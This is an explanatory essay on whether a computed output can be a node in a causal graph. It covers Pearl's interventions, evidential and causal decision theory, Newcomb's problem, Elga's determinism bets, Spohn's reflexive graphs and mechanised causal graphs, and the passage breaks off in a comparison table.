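# Where a computed output belongs in a causal graph

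## Causal graphs, interventions and Newcomb's problem

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to one of its direct effects. Epidemiologists, economists and statisticians use these graphs to tell causes from correlations and to predict what would happen if someone set one of the variables by hand. The approach began with the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and owes much of its modern form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Decision theorists borrowed it because choosing an act is much like setting a variable by hand. They then had to ask whether the result of a calculation can be a variable in the graph, as rain, medicines and the positions of switches can, a question epidemiologists can usually ignore.

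Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. Someone who has inspected both machines transistor by transistor, but has not worked out the product, does not know which digits will appear. She is still sure that the two screens will agree. She can draw a graph of the physical causes that includes the factory that built the machines and the exact state of each one before it runs. But she already knows all of those causes, so nothing in the graph explains why her beliefs about the two screens remain correlated.

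An obvious remedy is to add a variable for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen. Whether one accepts this variable matters little for calculators, but it matters a good deal for a person whose choice someone else has predicted by running the same reasoning, because the graph determines what counts as depending on her choice.

### Equations behind the arrows

The arrows are shorthand for equations. Every variable X_i has one of the form

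X_i = f_i(parents of X_i, u_i)

where the parents are the variables with arrows into X_i, and u_i, the error term, stands for every influence on X_i that the graph leaves out. The arrows must not form a loop. "Error" is an unlucky name, since u_i need not be noise: as Yudkowsky points out, it can hold any background fact that nobody has written into the model. Once the error terms have values, the equations fix everything else, so all the probability in the model sits in the error terms.

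A small example comes from Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet. Leaving aside a fifth variable, for slipperiness, the equations are:

- Season = u_1
- Rain = f_2(Season, u_2)
- Sprinkler = f_3(Season, u_3)
- Wet = f_4(Rain, Sprinkler, u_4)

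Suppose that half of all days fall in a dry season and half in a wet one. It rains on 10% of dry-season days and 70% of wet-season days. The sprinkler is on for 80% of dry-season days and 20% of wet-season days. The pavement is wet exactly when it has rained or the sprinkler is on.

The Markov condition is the requirement that the error terms be independent of one another: whatever else makes for rain has nothing to do with whatever else makes someone turn on the sprinkler. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that, when this holds, the direct causes of a variable screen it off from everything except its own effects. To screen off is to make two variables independent by learning the value of a third. On a random day the chance of rain is 40%. On a day when the sprinkler is on it is only 22%, because a running sprinkler suggests a dry season. But for someone who already knows that the season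 is dry, the sprinkler is no evidence at all, and the chance of rain is 10% whether it is on or off. Every correlation among the variables therefore has to come from arrows in the graph, and the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

Learning a common effect, by contrast, can make independent causes dependent. In the dry season, whether it rains is independent of whether the sprinkler is on. Once we also know that the pavement is wet, the two become dependent, because if it has not rained, the sprinkler must be on.

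An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. It replaces the variable's equation with that value, which in the graph means cutting the arrows into the variable, and it leaves every other function unchanged. Pearl writes turning the sprinkler on as do(Sprinkler = on). A gardener who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season by doing so, so for her the chance of rain stays at 40%. The factor P(sprinkler | season) drops out of the product, and the other factors stay the same. Only variables downstream of the sprinkler respond, such as whether the pavement is wet. Pearl describes the contrast between observing that the sprinkler is on and turning it on as the difference between seeing and doing. The procedure assumes that each function describes a stable mechanism, which keeps working when another mechanism is changed.

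Counterfactuals need one step more, since they start from a day that has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the procedure, which is Pearl's:

1. Update the error terms on what one has observed.
2. Set the variable in question, replacing its equation.
3. Recompute everything else from the updated error terms and the altered equations.

If the sprinkler was on yesterday and the pavement was wet, would the pavement have been wet with the sprinkler off? The running sprinkler is evidence of a dry season, so the chance that it rained is 22%. The wet pavement doesn't change this, since the sprinkler alone would have wetted it. With the sprinkler set to off, the pavement is wet only if it rained, so the answer is 22%. A gardener who turns the sprinkler off on a day she knows nothing about should instead expect a wet pavement 40% of the time. The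 two probabilities differ because in a counterfactual we first learn what we can from the actual day, and only then intervene.

### The edge of the model

Every causal graph leaves some variables out. This one omits the wind, the gardener's holidays and the tilt of the Earth. Whoever draws the graph chooses which variables to include, and the influence of the others goes into the error terms. This is harmless only while the error terms stay independent. If the season were left out, for instance, its influence would end up in both u_2 and u_3, and rain and sprinkler would vary together with nothing in the graph to account for it.

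Yudkowsky gives a neater example. Someone rolls a die, seals two copies of the result in separate envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, an assistant rolls a second die and adds the number in the envelope. In a graph that contains only the two local dice and the two sums, the sums are independent, but in reality they are correlated. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelopes must be at least 4, so the sum on Neptune cannot be 4. Adding that number to the graph fixes the error, because the two sums are independent once it is known.

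Pearl treats this as the general pattern. He takes large-scale systems to be deterministic and considers a model good enough once the causes it omits are independent of one another. A leftover correlation is then a sign that the graph needs another variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several exceptions. Measurements on entangled particles are correlated, though no ordinary common cause screens them off. The same is true of variables whose definitions overlap, such as a household's income and the income of one of its members. A common cause may also fail to screen off its effects from one another if the graph records it too coarsely. A leftover correlation is therefore good evidence of a missing cause, but not proof.

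The calculators are awkward because the usual remedy is to open something that is still closed, like the envelope in the dice example, and here the inspector has already opened everything.

### Two rules of choice

To maximise expected utility, an agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability given an act, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about which probability to use. Evidential decision theory uses P(outcome | act), so it favours the act the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Causal decision theory uses P(outcome | do(act)), which treats the act as an intervention, so it favours the act with the best expected effects.

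The case for the causal rule rests on examples like the Encyclopedia's Cheryl. On one day in five she has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot detect. With the deficiency she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; without it both chances are 10%. A banana is worth one unit to her, and a migraine is worth minus twenty. Eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency, so the probability of a migraine is about 65% if she eats one and about 12% if she doesn't. Evidential expected utility is roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so under the evidential rule, at least in its simplest form, Cheryl should not eat bananas. But bananas do not cause migraines. If she treats her choice as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 26% either way, and eating has the higher expected utility, −4.2 against −5.2.

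Many philosophers think that the causal answer is clearly right here. But if Cheryl believes that she is intervening, she no longer believes that the deficiency influences what she eats. Eating a banana is then no longer evidence of the deficiency, and the two rules agree. The example may therefore show only that Cheryl has the wrong graph for someone in the middle of deciding, and it does not by itself show that the evidential rule is wrong.

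### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that suggests the opposite conclusion, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain.

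Nozick gave no percentage for the predictor's accuracy. His chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes before using 90% for the sake of calculation, and Yudkowsky's predictor has been right in each of a thousand games. If the chooser values money in proportion to its amount, the evidential rule recommends taking one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. At 99%, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under the causal rule, the chooser assigns some probability p to the million being there, and p is the same whatever she does. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both.

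As a graph of physical events, Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Cheryl's breakfast. The chooser's state of mind in the morning influences the prediction, and through it the contents of the box, as well as what she does an hour later. Cutting the arrow into the act leaves the contents unchanged. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, noticed the similarity to cases of this kind and challenged those who take only one to explain why it is right to ignore the correlation in those cases but act on it in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, early defenders of the causal rule, held that the structure is the same. An extra variable in the graph could make it different. If the predictor works by running the chooser's own reasoning, then the choice and the prediction look more like the two calculators than like the banana and the migraine.

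In the transparent-boxes version, the chooser can also see into the second box. Gary Drescher's forum post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* gives the predictor an infallible simulator of the chooser. In the plain version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if the simulated chooser takes that box alone when she sees $1,000,000 in it. Drescher adds a complication with a digit of pi to test which mathematical facts a decision can change. A comment on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* explains how the rule applies even to someone who would take both boxes. She will never meet a full box if the simulator is infallible, but the predictor can still show a simulated full box to a simulation of her and see what happens.

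The evidential rule no longer favours one box once the chooser has seen the million, at least if she gives the predictor some chance of error. Taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the million is missing, and it gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Causal and evidential theorists alike will take both boxes if they see the million, so a good predictor will rarely put it there for them.

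### Uncertainty about computations

Saying that a predictor runs the chooser's own reasoning requires a distinction between algorithms and computations, which programmers tend to conflate. An algorithm is a template, such as "multiply by X", whose result varies with its input. A computation is an algorithm together with its inputs, such as 678 × 987, so its output is the same wherever it runs. Two calculators running the same program on different numbers share an algorithm but not a computation, so their outputs can differ. The distinction matters when the boxes are transparent. A person looking at a full box and the same person looking at an empty one apply the same algorithm to different inputs, so they can choose differently without contradiction.

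A computation's output can be treated as a variable, even though it is fixed, because someone can know the computation's full specification and still be uncertain about its result. This is called logical uncertainty. For example, if a reliable source tells the inspector that the product is either 669186 or 669168, she may reasonably assign a probability of 50% to each until she calculates it.

Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and so has no probability. Yudkowsky replies that the same objection would apply to a die roll already sealed in an envelope. It may also apply to a ball drawn from a churning barrel, since the balls' motions could be entirely deterministic; the probability measures what the person drawing does not know. He also imagines offering the objector a choice between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads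 four times in a row. Any sensible person would choose the first, which means treating 669186 as less than certain.

This is a good argument that a decider who cannot finish every calculation needs something that works like a probability for the results. It leaves open where those probabilities come from, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and he suggests asking a human mathematician for now. It also leaves open whether the results belong in a causal graph. In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, he remarks that Pearl's system does not include logical uncertainty, and describes his own work as an unfinished attempt to add it while obeying Pearl's rules. He also grants there that logical uncertainty is peculiar because it goes away if one analyses it enough.

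### Where the node could go

There are four main views. The most conservative allows only physical events as variables, so the node for a decision is the act itself, and the chooser in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes. Others also keep the graph physical but intervene earlier in it, on an inner state of the decider, such as the disposition or intention that produces the act and that the predictor may have detected. Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of the abstract computation, with arrows to every physical process that carries it out, including the chooser's brain and the predictor's simulation. Still others use no graph, and the decider supposes that her own program returns a certain output and works out directly what payoff follows. Drescher suggested much the same when he asked why anyone with a module that could trace dependencies among computations would not simply use it to solve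 the decision problem.

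## The view that only physical events can be nodes

The conservative view starts from what an arrow means. An arrow from rain to a wet pavement means that changing whether it rains would change whether the pavement is wet, at least for some settings of the other variables. An experimenter can, in principle, test this. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) hold in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that this makes the equations of a causal model objective, because once someone has picked the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. The choice of variables is partly up to the modeller, but some choices are plainly bad. Those who hold the conservative view object that a node for a mathematical result breaks rules that modellers already had good reasons to accept.

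### What may count as a variable

Without some rule about which variables are allowed, the interventionist test for causes can give absurd results. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, describes a person with a headache who also gets a rash from apples. An experimenter wants to know whether headaches cause rashes, so he cures the headache with a painkiller and watches her skin. Suppose the model also includes a variable that equals 1 if she eats apples or takes no painkiller, and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 before the experiment. The test requires the experimenter to hold it at 1 while he gives her the painkiller, which he can do only by feeding her an apple. She gets a rash, and curing her headache appears to have caused it. Hoffmann-Kolss would exclude either-or variables that combine very different causal powers, but would keep harmless ones such as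 "eats apples or apple products".

Halpern and Hitchcock are more concerned with logically related variables. Suppose one variable records whether Martha says hello and another whether she says it loudly. If she had not said hello, she would not have said it loudly, but saying hello does not cause her to say it loudly. Nobody could set the first variable to "no" and the second to "yes", so a model with both variables allows an intervention that makes no sense.

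Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, gives the condition a general form, close to one the philosopher James Woodward has proposed. For any selection that leaves out at least one variable, it must be possible to set the selected variables to every combination of their values by separate interventions. These interventions may be far beyond human powers, as long as they are not impossible in the strongest sense, as a married bachelor is.

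A product of two numbers fails even this generous test. Suppose a graph has a node for 678 × 987 and an arrow from it to each calculator's screen. The screens pass, since someone could rewire the calculator in Mongolia to show 669168 while the one on Neptune shows 669186. But testing the arrows would require changing the product, which is 669186 in every possible circumstance. The modeller could allow the node only that value, and the graph would then pass. But a variable that cannot vary makes no difference to anything, so the arrows from it would represent no effect.

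Causal reasoning often concerns changes that nobody could make. Woodward gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet there may be no physical way to alter the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by another route, since whatever moved the moon might pull on the oceans too. Woodward still allows us to suppose such a change, because we can use Newtonian mechanics to work out what would follow. He distinguishes this case from interventions that are mathematically incoherent, and changing the product of 678 and 987 seems to be one of those. The product is 669186, so if it were 669168, the two numbers would be equal and 18 would equal 0.

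Someone who wants the product in the graph cannot rely on the exemption that philosophers have sought for mental states. A headache depends on the state of the brain, and nobody can remove it while leaving the brain exactly as it was. Woodward (2022) argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that an intervention on such an upper-level variable need not leave the lower level unchanged, since that requirement would make upper-level variables causally inert. But the headache could have been absent if the brain had been in a different state, whereas no rearrangement of calculators gives 678 and 987 a different product.

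A bolder answer is to drop the requirement that the change be possible. Pearl's algebra allows one to write Screen = Product and then set Product to 669168. But it also allows an equation that makes an animal's blood warm or cold according to whether it is a kitten or a lizard, and one can then "set" the animal to lizard. Being a kitten would then be a cause of warm blood, although nobody has a clear idea of what turning a kitten into a lizard would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of entangled particles, whose spins would count as causally related without this requirement, against the judgement of most physicists.

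The strict reading rules out some causal claims that some readers find obvious, such as that being a raven can cause a bird to be black. It has also led some statisticians to deny that claims that race or gender causes anything have a clear meaning. The exclusion of products is therefore only as well supported as the strict reading, which I think is the better supported of the two readings but not the only reasonable one.

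Leaving a variable out can also be a mistake. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering counts both throws as causes. If the modeller adds variables for which rock hits the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) concludes that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that modellers can abuse. Halpern and Hitchcock judge that choice by whether the resulting equations mislead about observations as well as interventions, and the inspector who expects both screens to agree is predicting an observation. So anyone who leaves the product out of her graph has to explain that agreement some other way.

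### The calculators without a product

On the conservative view, physical events explain why both screens show 669186. The same engineers designed both machines, and someone arranged for both to receive the same two numbers. In the graph, arrows run from these events to the state of each machine, and from each machine's state to its screen. An observer who knows both states exactly and has worked out their consequences assigns probability 1 to 669186 appearing on each screen, and probability 1 to it appearing on both. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the screens are independent given the states of the machines. The Markov condition therefore holds, and no correlation remains for another node to explain.

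The inspector differs from this observer only in not having done the sum. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for her uncertainty about the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as one of the theory's standard properties that a tautology has probability 1, so anything entailed by what she knows for certain also has probability 1. She gives each of two candidate answers 50% because she hasn't finished the arithmetic, and it would be odd to add a cause to the world for that reason.

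Repeated trials support this. If the two machines multiply 678 by 987 a thousand times, both show 669186 every time. Neither screen varies, so there is no correlation between them. If someone types in a new pair of numbers each time, the screens vary together, but their common cause is the typing, which is a physical event. Someone can accept all this and still think that arithmetic helps explain what the screens show, as long as they don't call the explanation causal.

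I think this is the right treatment of the calculators. On this view, the inspector should finish the sum. But a person facing Newcomb's boxes can't do the same before she chooses, because for her, finishing the calculation is making the choice.

### Newcomb's problem with a node for the act

In the physical graph of Newcomb's problem, the chooser's state of mind in the morning lies behind both the prediction and her act. Let q be the probability she gives to having been in a one-boxing state of mind that morning. If the predictor reads such states correctly 99% of the time, the probability that the box is full is

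p = 0.99 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

which lies somewhere between 1% and 99%. Setting the act by hand leaves q where it was, and therefore p as well, so two boxes stay $1,000 ahead whatever she believes about her morning self. If she is nearly sure that she was a two-boxer then, so that p is 1%, one box is worth $10,000 and two are worth $11,000. If she is nearly sure of the opposite, the comparison is $990,000 against $991,000.

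The calculation is the same for two exact copies in separate rooms, each of whom can either take $1,000 for herself or have $1,000,000 sent to the other. Here p is the probability that the other copy sends the million. Setting one copy's act does not change the other's, so each takes the $1,000 and neither gets the million.

People who follow this rule in Newcomb's problem end up far poorer on average than people who take one box. Gibbard and Harper replied that irrational people will do well if a good predictor chooses to reward them. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have gotten $1,000,000 by taking only that box.

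### Whether a choice is an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), the computer scientist Christopher Meek and the philosopher Clark Glymour proposed that causal and evidential deciders can follow the same rule of choice, weighting outcomes by ordinary conditional probabilities. On their account, the two disagree about whether the choice will be an intervention, which is a matter of fact.

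Adding a switch to the graph, with an arrow to the act, makes the idea precise. When the switch is off, the act has its usual causes, including the state of mind that the predictor detected. When the switch is on, something outside the graph sets the act. Conditioning on "one box, switch on" gives the same probabilities as do(one box), so a causal decider is someone who believes that the switch is on. An evidential decider's probabilities come from conditioning on "one box, switch off".

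If that diagnosis is right, two-boxing requires a lot of confidence. Suppose the chooser assigns probability r to the switch being on, that p is 50% when it is on, and that she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two whether it is on or off. The probability of a full box is then 0.5r + 0.99(1 − r) if she takes one box and 0.5r + 0.01(1 − r) if she takes both. The difference is 0.98(1 − r), which is worth more than the extra $1,000 unless r is above about 99.9%. So she should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that her choice escapes the causes the predictor relies on. Feeling free gives her little reason to be that certain, since the people in the predictor's record presumably felt free too.

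But a causal theorist need not accept the diagnosis. An engineer can ask what would happen if a valve closed without believing that someone is about to close it from outside the system. Similarly, a chooser may be able to use do(act) to work out what an act would cause, whatever she believes about where her acts come from. This seems to me the better defence of the act node, because she need not think she is an exception to the predictor's record. She must still be able to suppose that she acts differently while the causes of her act stay the same.

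### A different act in a deterministic world

In a deterministic world, the complete state at one time and the laws of nature together fix what happens at every other time. If a chooser is in fact going to take both boxes, any world in which she takes one has either a different past or different laws. Cutting the arrow into the act keeps the past and gives up the laws, which is why David Lewis described the supposition as a small "miracle". This is awkward for anyone who rejects the product as a node because it could not have been different, since the act could not have been different either, given the past and the laws.

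The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets in which this awkwardness leads to bad advice, and *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) adapts two of them. In "Betting on the laws", D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and the agent's evidence favours D. She can raise her hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D. She cares only about being right, which is worth one unit to her, and she is sure that her choice has no influence on whether D is true. Obviously she should raise her hand.

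Following a rule that keeps the past fixed and allows miracles leads her to the opposite choice. Suppose she is 90% confident of D, with that 90% split equally between pasts that would lead her, under D, to raise her hand and pasts that would lead her to keep it down. If she supposes that she raises it, D is true only if the past is of the first sort, because with the other sort a raised hand would break the laws. Endorsing D is therefore worth 0.45. If she supposes that she keeps her hand down, D is true only if the past is of the second sort, so D is false with probability 0.55, and denying it is worth 0.55. She therefore denies D despite being 90% confident of it. The margin in favour of denial always equals her probability that D is false, however the 90% is split.

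She could avoid this by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary, but then she runs into the second case, "Newcomb on the past". Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She gains a large amount M if H is true and a small amount T if she keeps her hand down. Nothing she does now can influence the year 1900, so she does better by T if she keeps her hand down, whether or not H is true. This is the argument for taking two boxes. But if she keeps the laws fixed, supposing that she raises her hand means supposing a past that leads to it, so under the rule she should raise it if M is large enough.

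Elga proves that no rule of a very broad kind gets both cases right. The rules he considers value an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. They include the evidential rule and the main causal ones, and do(act) fits the same pattern. Any such rule has to assign probabilities of this form:

| Supposing that she | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
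| raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, and if D and H are both true, she cannot keep her hand down. In the first case, the rule favours endorsing D only if a is greater than d + f. In the second case, it favours keeping her hand down, however large M is compared with T, only if a + b is no greater than d. Together, these conditions require d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f would have to be negative, which is impossible because b and f are probabilities.

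The same table shows that one cannot always follow the usual causal advice to hold fixed whatever one cannot influence. Holding H fixed requires a + b = d, and holding D fixed requires a = e, where a and e both equal the probability of D. The bottom row adds up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a cannot exceed one half. Anyone who thinks D is more likely than not therefore cannot hold both the laws and the distant past fixed.

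### Replies

Some causal theorists would give up the verdict on the first bet. Adam Bales has expressed sympathy with the idea that if determinism is true, a present choice does influence which laws hold. This is less strange than it sounds to people who think laws summarise everything that happens, including the choice, but it still leaves the agent denying what she believes.

Others would give up the second verdict. A causal theorist can build on work by Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer and say that if the agent had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. The agent should then raise her hand in "Newcomb on the past", and if that seems wrong, it may be because hardly anyone cares about the exact state of the world in 1900. The change in the past might be microscopic, so that the contents of an ordinary Newcomb box would stay the same and the theorist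 could still recommend two-boxing. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson reach a similar result by excluding from the calculation any combination of an act and a causal hypothesis that the laws rule out.

James Joyce denies that a case like "Newcomb on the past" is a genuine Newcomb problem, and Williamson and Sandgren offer a similar argument, among others, about "Betting on the laws". The conditions on variables also support rejecting these cases. Nobody could set D and H to true while setting the hand to stay down, so the three variables fail the test that the product failed and cannot all belong to one causal graph. Pearl has also warned that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", and propositions about universal laws and the complete state of the world in 1900 come close to including the whole universe. Alexander Reutlinger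 has objected that one can imagine a different state of the universe and compute what follows by the laws. Even if Pearl is right, rejecting these cases leaves the causal theorist with no advice for an agent about the first bet, where the right answer seemed obvious.

One can also reject the form of rule that Elga's proof assumes. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory does not have that form and gives the desired verdict in both cases, though Robert Bassett has proposed a counterexample to the theory. Elga considers a rule that holds the laws fixed in one problem and the past in the other, but nobody has a general method for choosing which to hold fixed when a problem combines the two bets. He thinks each way out is viable and wishes he did not have to choose.

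Another response, which bears directly on the calculators, uses counterfactuals that range over impossible worlds, which Daniel Nolan and Wolfgang Schwarz have explored. In such worlds the past and the laws could both stay as they are while the agent acts differently, which would preserve both verdicts. But a defender of physical nodes who accepts impossible worlds for the act can no longer exclude the product merely because it could not have been different. She would need to explain why we may suppose an impossible act but not an impossible product. The best explanation available is probably Woodward's point about the moon: we can use physics to work out in detail what follows from a raised hand, but we have no way in arithmetic to work out what follows if 678 × 987 is 669168.

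## The view that the decider's inner state is the node

Newcomb's predictor cannot observe the act, which has not happened yet, so it has to work from something that already exists, such as the chooser's brain. If it is accurate, that is presumably because the same thing later produces the act. The chooser's state of mind in the morning is therefore already a variable in the physical graph, with arrows to both the prediction and the act. Someone who refuses to put a product of two numbers into a causal graph can still accept this variable. She can then suppose that the chooser sets it directly, so that both the prediction and the act change with it.

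### Three places to intervene

Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, presented this option alongside two others. She considered agents that list their possible actions, work out what would happen if they took each one, and pick the best. Pearl's procedure gives such an agent a way to work out the consequences of setting a variable, but doesn't specify which variable to set. The variable could be the agent's act, its "innards" (Salamon's term for the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions), or the output of the algorithm it carries out.

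In Newcomb's problem, an agent that treats its act as the variable it sets takes both boxes. An agent that sets its inner state instead takes one box, because it reasons that if it had one-boxing circuitry, the predictor would detect this when scanning its brain and fill the opaque box. An agent that sets the output of its algorithm also takes one box. The last two agents differ mainly in dilemmas that involve a separate copy of the agent, because the agent's circuitry does not cause the copy's circuitry.

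In reply to a reader, Salamon said this reasoning assumes that an agent must treat the variable it sets as uncorrelated with everything except that variable's effects. For an innards agent, those effects are the physical effects of its circuitry.

The assumption also affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor reads the chooser's genome from a blood sample taken at birth, never looks at her brain, and is right 99% of the time. The genome is a cause of her inner state. Setting the state cuts the arrow from the genome and leaves the prediction unchanged, so an innards agent takes both boxes. If a predictor with the same record scans her brain instead, the innards agent takes only one. The view therefore gives no single answer to Newcomb's problem, because the original story doesn't specify what the predictor looks at. An evidential theorist will think the difference is irrelevant, since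 the odds are the same. A causal theorist has less reason to object, because causal theorists have always held that the source of a correlation matters.

### The boxes at 99%

Suppose that the predictor does read the chooser's state, and reads it correctly 99% of the time. The expected winnings for each combination of state and act are:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing state | $990,000 | $991,000 |
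| Two-boxing state | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A chooser who sets her act stays in one row of the table and gains $1,000 by moving to the right. If she sets her state instead, and the state produces the matching act, she compares the top left with the bottom right. Taking one box is then worth $990,000, and taking both is worth $11,000. The evidential rule gives the same figures, but here they come from an intervention, and every arrow in the graph is an ordinary causal arrow that runs forward in time.

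The best outcome is in the top-right cell, where the chooser has a one-boxing state of mind when the predictor looks but then takes both boxes. Two-boxers can fairly point out that physics doesn't forbid this. But very few people manage it against a predictor with a 99% record, and someone whose state of mind really does produce her act won't.

### Spohn's reflexive graphs

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 and then changed his mind. Two-boxers usually excuse their smaller winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, which had come to sound "self-pitying" to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even a causal decider should take one box.

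He starts from what he calls a decision graph, which shows the problem as the decider sees it while she is deciding. Its act nodes have no arrows into them and no probabilities. In 1977 he explained why the probabilities are missing, in a passage that a commenter quotes under the forum post *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*. People show how likely they think an event is by the odds at which they will bet on it, but someone offered a bet on her own act cares only about whether the winnings make the act worth performing, not about the odds. In the decision graph for Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff, and no arrow connects them to each other, so the chooser takes both boxes.

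This graph leaves out the decision itself. Spohn adds a node for the decision situation, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act. He calls the larger graph reflexive because the decider now appears in her own picture of the problem. Each act node has exactly one parent, the decision situation that produces it. But a decision situation can also have effects that do not pass through the act, and Spohn says that his argument "stands and falls" with this possibility. Such effects are common, since people constantly learn each other's states of mind from speech, gestures and faces, as Spohn points out in a later research proposal, *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*.

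Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows what the extra node does. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and the payment depends only on the scan. At noon she will have no reason to drink, and she can foresee this, so it seems she cannot honestly form the intention. For Spohn, what she should do depends on when she decides. If she decides at noon, her decision comes too late to influence the scan, and she should decide not to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision, which he understands to include refusing to reconsider, is a cause of both the scan result and the drinking. She should then decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

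Newcomb's problem also has two possible reflexive graphs. Ellery Eells drew one in 1982, in which some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the chooser's decision situation, and the decision situation produces the act. Eells argued that the chooser's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires screens off the unknown factor from her act. The act is then no longer evidence about the prediction, so she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision situation is itself the common cause, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. In that graph, the better decision is to take one box.

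Spohn also wants to recover this verdict in the smaller graph, where the decider compares acts and no node represents her decision, so he needs a rule for removing a node. When a modeller removes a common cause, its two effects are still correlated. Under Spohn's general rule, the modeller represents this correlation by drawing an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. In Newcomb's problem, that arrow would run from the prediction to the act. But the decider's graph allows no arrows into acts, so the arrow would be removed, and the argument for taking one box would be lost. Spohn therefore changes the rule for decision situations and draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, whichever came first. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it stands for the missing common cause and not for an influence on the past.

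He defends the change by arguing that timing should not matter. If the predictor had read the chooser's mind after she acted, the ordinary rule would have drawn the arrow away from the act, and the arrow would have survived. Whether the reading comes before or after the act, a single state has two effects. This argument is persuasive if the chooser sets the decision. But a two-boxer who thinks she sets the act will regard the correlation as irrelevant and remove the arrow in both cases. So the shadow arrow can reproduce the verdict of the larger graph, but it gives a two-boxer no new reason to accept that verdict.

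### A node for every rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) takes the functions that connect the variables in an ordinary causal graph and makes them variables too. Each ordinary variable gets an additional parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. For a sprinkler on a timer, the mechanism would be the program that sets the seasons in which it runs. For an act, the mechanism is the decider's decision rule, which specifies what she does for each thing she might see. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, and the graph needs no separate variable for her predisposition.

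These nodes help most when the boxes are transparent. The chooser then sees what the predictor has done, so an arrow runs from the prediction to her act. If the prediction also depended on her act, the arrows would form a loop. This would be a problem for the predictor as well as for the graph, because a contrary person could falsify every prediction of her act by resolving to take one box exactly when the million is missing. If the prediction depends on her rule instead, there is no loop. She would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the second box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing.

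MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by two questions. One is how a theory connects choices with outcomes. Besides the evidential and causal answers there is a functional one, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have developed: intervene in a graph where changing a rule changes it wherever the same code runs. The other question is whether the chooser takes account of what she sees. An updateful theory picks the best act given her observations, so the causal version maximises

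E[payoff | do(act), observations]

An updateless theory picks the best rule as if she had observed nothing:

E[payoff | do(decision rule)]

The answers combine into six theories, which behave as follows:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperates |
| Causal, updateful | both boxes | both boxes | defects |
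| Functional, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperates |
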